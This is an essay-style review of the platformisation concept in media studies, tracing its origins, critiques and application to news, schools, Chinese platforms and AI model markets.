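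Poell and Nieborg developed the concept most in the study of cultural production, which covers the making of news, games, music, videos and similar work. They published an article on the platformisation of cultural production in 2018, before the general definition appeared. With Brooke Erin Duffy, they expanded this work into a book, *Platforms and Cultural Production* (2021), which divides platform governance into three activities. Regulation sets the standards that outside companies must meet to connect to a platform, curation determines what people are likely to see, and moderation removes or blocks content. A video maker might therefore follow all of YouTube's rules and still lose most of her audience when YouTube changes its curation.

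The book also tries to avoid treating Western experience as the norm, which addresses a limit that Poell, Nieborg and van Dijck admitted in 2019. Poell thinks some organisations need not depend on platforms. He cites the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, which earn substantial income from subscriptions, donations and their own advertising. Smaller publishers often lack that option.

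Other researchers have applied the word to cities, cars and digital advertising, as Helmond and van der Vlist document. It has also reached marketing theory, where *The Platformization of Consumer Culture* credits Helmond with arguing that social media companies "colonized" the open web through buttons and APIs, and cites van Dijck for the view that platforms have become its backbone. Such examples show that the word has spread, but they are weaker evidence that the 2019 definition was influential, since authors can take the term from Helmond or from van Dijck's other work.

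Some scholars speak of an "Amsterdam school" of platform studies, a label dating back to at least 2019. The name is reasonable because Helmond developed the concept at the University of Amsterdam, Poell works there, and van Dijck was a professor there before she moved to Utrecht. But Nieborg works in Toronto, and the supposed members do not share one method. Helmond traces code and data, while van Dijck writes mostly about institutions and public values.

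Poell says the 2019 article was an attempt to start a conversation between business scholars and political economists. He says the two groups did not cite each other, publish in the same journals or attend the same conferences. He also recalls that enthusiasm for internet companies dominated until about 2012 or 2013, and that public debate turned sharply critical after the American presidential election of 2016. A critical concept of platforms therefore appeared when many people wanted one, which may have helped it spread.

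In *The Platformization of Everything*, Helmond (2026) welcomes the concept's use across disciplines but complains that writers often confuse platformisation with digitisation, which has made the term less precise. A hospital that replaces paper files with its own database, for example, has digitised its records. Under the 2019 definition, platformisation would begin only if a platform's infrastructure, market or rules became part of how the hospital works.

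### Did the concept influence policy?

The 2019 article's direct influence on policy is unproven, though Poell, Nieborg and van Dijck hoped to have some. They wrote that public institutions can regulate platformisation democratically and effectively only if people understand how it works, and van Dijck addressed European regulators directly. She was also president of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences in 2017, which gave her a more prominent public position than most media scholars have.

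Some later European law resembles what van Dijck and her colleagues recommended. The Digital Markets Act imposes duties on the largest platforms in advance, whereas the fines against Google came after the harm. She and her colleagues had reported in 2019 that legal scholars were calling for such measures. The Act also applies to particular services, such as Apple's App Store, much as the firewall van Dijck and her colleagues proposed would have applied to Google Search rather than to all of Google.

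But European officials had their own reasons to act. By March 2019 the Commission had fined Google three times in three years, and Van Dijck and colleagues drew on those cases in their argument. They also cited a 2019 report on competition policy by Jacques Crémer, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and Heike Schweitzer as a sign that regulators were already rethinking their approach. So media scholars were also taking ideas from regulators. To show that the scholars influenced regulators, a historian would need evidence such as drafts, consultation records or interviews with the officials who wrote the law.

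## What have later studies and critics found when they used the concept?

Poell, Nieborg and van Dijck illustrated their definition with app stores, but they did not compare countries or say how to measure platformisation. Other researchers have since done both. Some have criticised the concept as too vague or too Western, and several now apply it to AI.

### One company with two apps

The Chinese company ByteDance runs two versions of the same short-video app, Douyin in China and TikTok in other countries. The apps look alike and have similar functions, but their markets and the governments that regulate them are very different.

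Kaye, Chen and Zeng (2021) compared Douyin and TikTok in *The co-evolution of two Chinese mobile short video apps*. They used the app walkthrough method, in which researchers go through an app screen by screen and record what users can do and what the design encourages. They looked at infrastructure, business models and governance, which are close to the three institutional dimensions in the 2019 definition.

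Kaye and colleagues describe ByteDance's approach as "parallel platformization". ByteDance developed two products side by side, each with its own users, business partners and rules, whereas Western platform companies have usually taken one product abroad and adapted it to each region.

The app-store example could not support this kind of comparison because Apple's and Google's stores have different owners and technology, so it is hard to tell whether a difference between them comes from the company or from its surroundings. Douyin and TikTok share an owner and much of their design, so their surroundings are a more likely explanation for their differences. But China differs from TikTok's markets in both its economy and its government, and comparing two apps cannot show which matters more. A walkthrough also covers only what appears on the screen, so it would miss a change in how the recommendation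 algorithm ranks videos.

Li (2025), in *Parallel Platformization of Health*, applies the idea of parallel platformisation to health professionals, who use Douyin and TikTok to mix medical education with entertainment. Li contrasts this idea with the assumption that platforms make practices more alike everywhere. Under that assumption, doctors' videos on the two apps should come to resemble each other, whereas parallel development could leave the videos quite different even though the doctors have nearly the same tools.

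### Measuring platformisation in 46 countries

In *Comparing the platformization of news media systems*, Nielsen and Fletcher (2023) used online surveys from 46 countries to study how far platforms had changed the way people get news. Over 90% of internet users had used at least one social platform, so counting users would make almost every country look equally platformised. Nielsen and Fletcher therefore measured how many people used social platforms for news and how many still went directly to news organisations' own websites and apps. Both measures varied widely between countries.

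In 2026, 18% of people in Germany named social media and video networks as their main source of news, compared with 48% in Indonesia. The German figure rose by 4 percentage points in a year and the Indonesian figure by 8, so the gap between the two countries widened. These figures are based on a stricter measure than Nielsen and Fletcher's, since many people get some news from social media without relying mainly on it.

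Nielsen and Fletcher linked part of the variation to the history of newspapers. In countries where the newspaper market used to be strong, fewer people get news through platforms and more go directly to news sites. This may be because people who grew up with a particular newspaper look for it by name online. Strong newspapers may also have had more money to spend on good websites. But newspapers may not have caused the difference, because these countries may also be richer or have older populations.

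In their 2019 article, Poell, Nieborg and van Dijck could not say how far platforms had spread in journalism, or why they had spread further in some countries. Nielsen and Fletcher measure this spread and partly explain the differences, but their measure covers only the audience. A newspaper whose readers all come directly to its website may still depend on platforms for its infrastructure and income, because it rents servers from Amazon and sells advertising through Google. A survey of readers would not detect this dependence.

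### Does the framework neglect culture?

Shi (2025), in *The Applicability of A Tripartite Platformisation Definition*, reviewed later research to see how well the three institutional dimensions cover it. Shi searched two academic databases and found 511 records, then excluded 302 as outside the field of communication, 148 for low citation impact, 7 for their dates and 4 because they were not in English. Of the remaining 50, Shi chose 20 for close reading.

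Many of these 20 studies dealt with culture, so Shi added it as a fourth category. The numbers in the text of the review do not quite match its table, which marks the dimensions each study covers:

| Dimension | Number in Shi's text | Number marked in Shi's table |
|---|---|---|
| Data infrastructures | 14 | 15 |
| Markets | 13 | 14 |
| Governance | 10 | 11 |
| Culture | 14 | 14 |
| All four | 6 | 6 |

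The gap for markets arises because the text counts only studies that combine markets with another dimension. The gaps for data infrastructures and governance look like counting errors. They do not affect the general result, since 17 of the 20 studies cover at least two dimensions.

Shi's classification is less reliable. The table lists Nielsen and Fletcher's article as only about culture, but Shi writes in the text that it focuses on data infrastructure. The "key finding" listed for Kaye and colleagues is a sentence from Poell, Nieborg and van Dijck's 2019 article.

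The sample is also a poor test of how other people use the framework. It includes the 2019 article itself and at least two earlier studies that the article cites. Poell, Nieborg or van Dijck wrote or co-wrote six of the 20. Selecting by citations probably made this worse, because it favours established authors and leaves out newer work.

Shi's conclusion that the framework needs a cultural dimension is mistaken as a criticism of the definition, because half of the definition is about the reorganisation of cultural practices and imaginations. Poell and colleagues also wrote that researchers should study institutions and practices together. Shi calls the definition "tripartite", which treats the three institutional dimensions as if they were all of it.

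But the complaint is partly fair as a criticism of how the article applies its definition. The article gives data infrastructures, markets and governance each a heading and a worked example. Culture has no heading and comes up in remarks under the others, such as the one about people sticking to 40 apps, so a student who copies the structure could easily leave it out. Shi also points out that the three dimensions do not cover race, ethnicity, gender or social class. The article does discuss gender when it describes the work of bloggers, but not in its app-store example.

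The drawback of a fourth heading for culture is that it might encourage researchers to describe habits apart from institutions, when Poell and colleagues wanted to know how the two change each other. Shi's fourth category also combines two different subjects, what people do on platforms and how platforms differ between countries. A study of Chinese regulation and a study of bloggers' working hours could both count as cultural, which makes the figure of 14 hard to interpret.

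### Is the concept too Western?

Shi also objects that research on Western platforms may not apply elsewhere. Poell and colleagues had already admitted that they could not cover global variations, but they maintained that platformisation "everywhere" involves changes in infrastructures, markets and governance, and that these changes take shape differently across countries.

Kaye and colleagues' study gives this some support, because similar categories worked for a Chinese app. Shi's sample is also less Western than one might expect, since five of the 20 studies are about East Asian platforms, including WeChat, Kuaishou and the messaging app LINE.

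Wu (2026), in *The politics of platformization*, raises the more fundamental problem that Chinese has its own word for platformisation, *pingtaihua*, with a separate history. It began in public administration as an approach to governing, and officials later applied it to the regulation of private platforms. Wu reconstructs this history from the words and aims of the people involved, rather than from categories that scholars developed to explain Silicon Valley. In Wu's account, the idea starts with the state and then reaches companies, whereas the 2019 account describes companies extending their platforms into public life.

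Yuan and Zhao (2025) reject the usual terms in the title of their study, *Neither "Platformization" Nor "Infrastructuralization"*. They examined a digital reform programme in Zhejiang Province and a smart-city project, City Brain, in its capital, Hangzhou. In cases like these, a public authority can help run a platform and also make the law that applies to it.

Adding more Chinese examples to the 2019 framework would not fully solve this problem. The framework's governance dimension leaves out state regulation, and its definition of a platform includes making money from data, which a city government may not intend to do. Most of the framework still seems useful, because government systems also have infrastructures, rules and effects on people's habits, but researchers would have to drop the assumption that the operator is a business.

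### From "digitization" to "transcoding"

Helmond is more concerned that the term is vague and gets confused with "digitization". She proposes a narrower definition in *The Platformization of Everything*, an article written for the tenth anniversary of *Social Media + Society*, the journal that published her original account.

Helmond now defines platformisation as a form of "transcoding" that is specific to each platform and makes practices and areas of life "platform-ready". In computing, transcoding means converting a file from one format to another, such as when a video site converts an uploaded film to play on phones. Helmond used "platform-ready" mainly for web data in 2015 and now extends it to what people do.

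To see how this differs from the 2019 definition, suppose a school replaces its paper registers and mark books with software on its own server. Under both definitions, that change is only digitisation. A few years later, the school switches to Google's classroom tools.

A researcher using the 2019 definition would study every part of a school's switch to Google. Pupils' work moves to Google's cloud (infrastructures). The school enters a market in which Google also deals with makers of educational apps (economic processes), and it accepts Google's terms (governmental frameworks). Teachers may start setting homework in the evening, and parents may come to expect marks within a day (practices and imaginations).

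A researcher using Helmond's definition would ask what the school had to convert. An essay becomes a file with a deadline, a submission time and a space for a mark. A teacher's encouraging remark in the corridor has no such format, so it stays outside the system unless someone types it in. If the school later judges teachers by what the system records, encouragement of this kind may start to seem less important than marks.

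If Google then starts charging for storage that used to be free, the charge is part of platformisation under the 2019 definition because it changes the economic relationship between the school and the platform. Under Helmond's definition, the charge is more of a consequence of platformisation, since the school has not made anything new platform-ready. Earlier conversions may still explain why the school pays, because converting ten years of coursework back would be expensive.

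Research on schools needs to draw on both Helmond's definition and the 2019 definition. *How platformisation affects pedagogical autonomy in primary schools* deals with the concerns that schools lose independence as institutions when they join a global digital infrastructure, and that teachers lose professional independence when platforms become part of their lessons. Helmond's definition is particularly useful for studying lessons because it directs attention to what teachers must change to fit the software. The 2019 definition makes it harder to overlook the platform's contract and price.

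Helmond's definition offers a clearer test but makes prices and contracts less central. It may not end the confusion, however. Writers who call the school's first step platformisation are already ignoring the 2019 definition, which excludes that step, and they could ignore a narrower definition too.

### Applying the concept to AI

Helmond and van Dijck have both extended their work to AI. In *New book*, which announces the textbook *Platforms: A Critical Introduction*, Helmond (2026) writes that attention has moved from social media to AI and cloud computing, but many of the concerns remain the same, including concentrated power, data extraction and dependence on infrastructure.

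The two scholars also edited *Governing the Digital Society* (2025) with Karin van Es and Fernando van der Vlist. The book came out of a Utrecht University research programme involving forty to fifty people from law, philosophy, education and other fields. In their introduction, van Dijck, van Es and colleagues (2025) ask how digital technologies govern societies and how societies should govern those technologies. The book thus covers states and public institutions more fully than the 2019 article did. The editors acknowledge its European focus.

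In their chapter *Fostering Autonomy in the Digital Classroom*, Kerssens and van Es (2025) argue that schools should protect their control over teaching as well as their control over data. A school that uses AI to personalise lessons could keep full control of its data and still lose some control over teaching. For example, it might store every test result on its own server but let the software choose each pupil's next exercise, which is an important teaching decision.

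Another chapter, by Lisanne Hummel, criticises the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, for concentrating on uses of AI in high-risk sectors. According to van Dijck and colleagues, Hummel argues that this focus neglects the early stages of an AI system's life, when large American companies strongly influence the conditions for developing it. In terms of van Dijck's tree, the proposal focused on the branches at the expense of the roots and trunk.

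### Which dimensions carry over?

The infrastructure dimension fits cloud computing well. Van der Vlist, Helmond and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI as Platform*, describe how Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide computing power and AI tools on which other businesses build their products. These businesses are complementors, like the developers of iPhone apps. The cloud companies also attract complementors through investments and partnerships, which often make the complementors dependent on them.

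Burkhardt and Rieder (2024), in *Foundation models are platform models*, discuss large AI models that companies train on broad collections of data and that people can use for many tasks. They argue that these models are programmable as well, because people can prompt them, or give them written instructions. A shop owner who tells a chatbot to answer customers politely and never promise a delivery date has adapted it without writing code. Because it is programmable, such a model would pass Marc Andreessen's test for a platform.

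The 2019 article's account of data needs more revision. It describes platforms as gathering data mainly from the people and businesses that use them or connect to them. AI companies also train models on text by people who may never have used their products. The framework doesn't include these people, because they are neither end-users nor complementors.

Helmond's idea of platform-readiness also applies less well to training AI models than to using them. A newspaper had to add Facebook's code to its pages before Facebook could count likes there, but a language model can learn from an article that its publisher never adapted, because the AI company does most of the conversion itself. Businesses that want a model to use their records or place orders still have to connect their systems to it.

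The market dimension applies only partly to AI. A cloud marketplace where companies sell AI software to other companies is a multi-sided market, much like an app store. Selling access to a model can be simpler. According to the OECD, developers can buy access through an API and pay by the token, a small unit of text. Suppose a start-up buys €10 worth of tokens and uses them to produce a contract review that it sells to a law firm for €50. The AI company has supplied the start-up, but it has not introduced the start-up to the law firm or decided how to divide its charges between them.

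Utrecht University's *What are platforms?*, an explainer based on Helmond's expertise, defines a platform as a system that connects different groups and lists ChatGPT and Claude as examples. A chatbot that offers other companies' services to its users clearly fits this definition. Simply selling access to a model by the token fits it less well, even though both may use the same software.

Evidence also conflicts on whether AI markets become concentrated, as Poell and colleagues said platform markets invariably do. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, call Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the dominant builders of AI models. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) describes strong competition for the lead. It finds that the number of developers whose models offer the best combinations of quality and price rose from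 2 to 8 in three years, and that developers typically stay in this group for only a few months. The OECD also calculates that quality-adjusted prices for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

Both accounts could be right, because a company can have the most customers without always having the best model. The OECD notes that data on market shares are hard to get. Competition between models does not guarantee competition in cloud computing. If eight developers rent computers from the same three companies, those companies earn money whichever model is ahead. Burkhardt and Rieder expect foundation models to strengthen the largest technology companies further, partly because customers become locked in. Falling prices are evidence against an easy monopoly in models, but they do not show how hard it is for a business to move its data and software to another cloud.

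The governance dimension applies best to AI companies, although it needs an additional instrument. These companies set prices and terms of access, as app stores do, and may compete with their own customers. Ramzanali and Wheeler want to bar model providers from unfairly giving rival applications worse prices, speed or quality of service. Their proposal resembles the European Commission's case against Google for favouring its own shopping service.

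AI companies can also build rules into a model's behaviour. The 2019 article's main example of governance by algorithm is app ranking. But a chatbot that declines a question or favours one side of a dispute shapes the answer itself, and the user may have no list of alternatives to compare it with. In *Governing the Digital Society*, Jing Zeng and Karin van Es examine this in ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot ErnieBot. They treat a system's ability to follow preset values as partly political, since companies, governments and other groups disagree about what those values should be.
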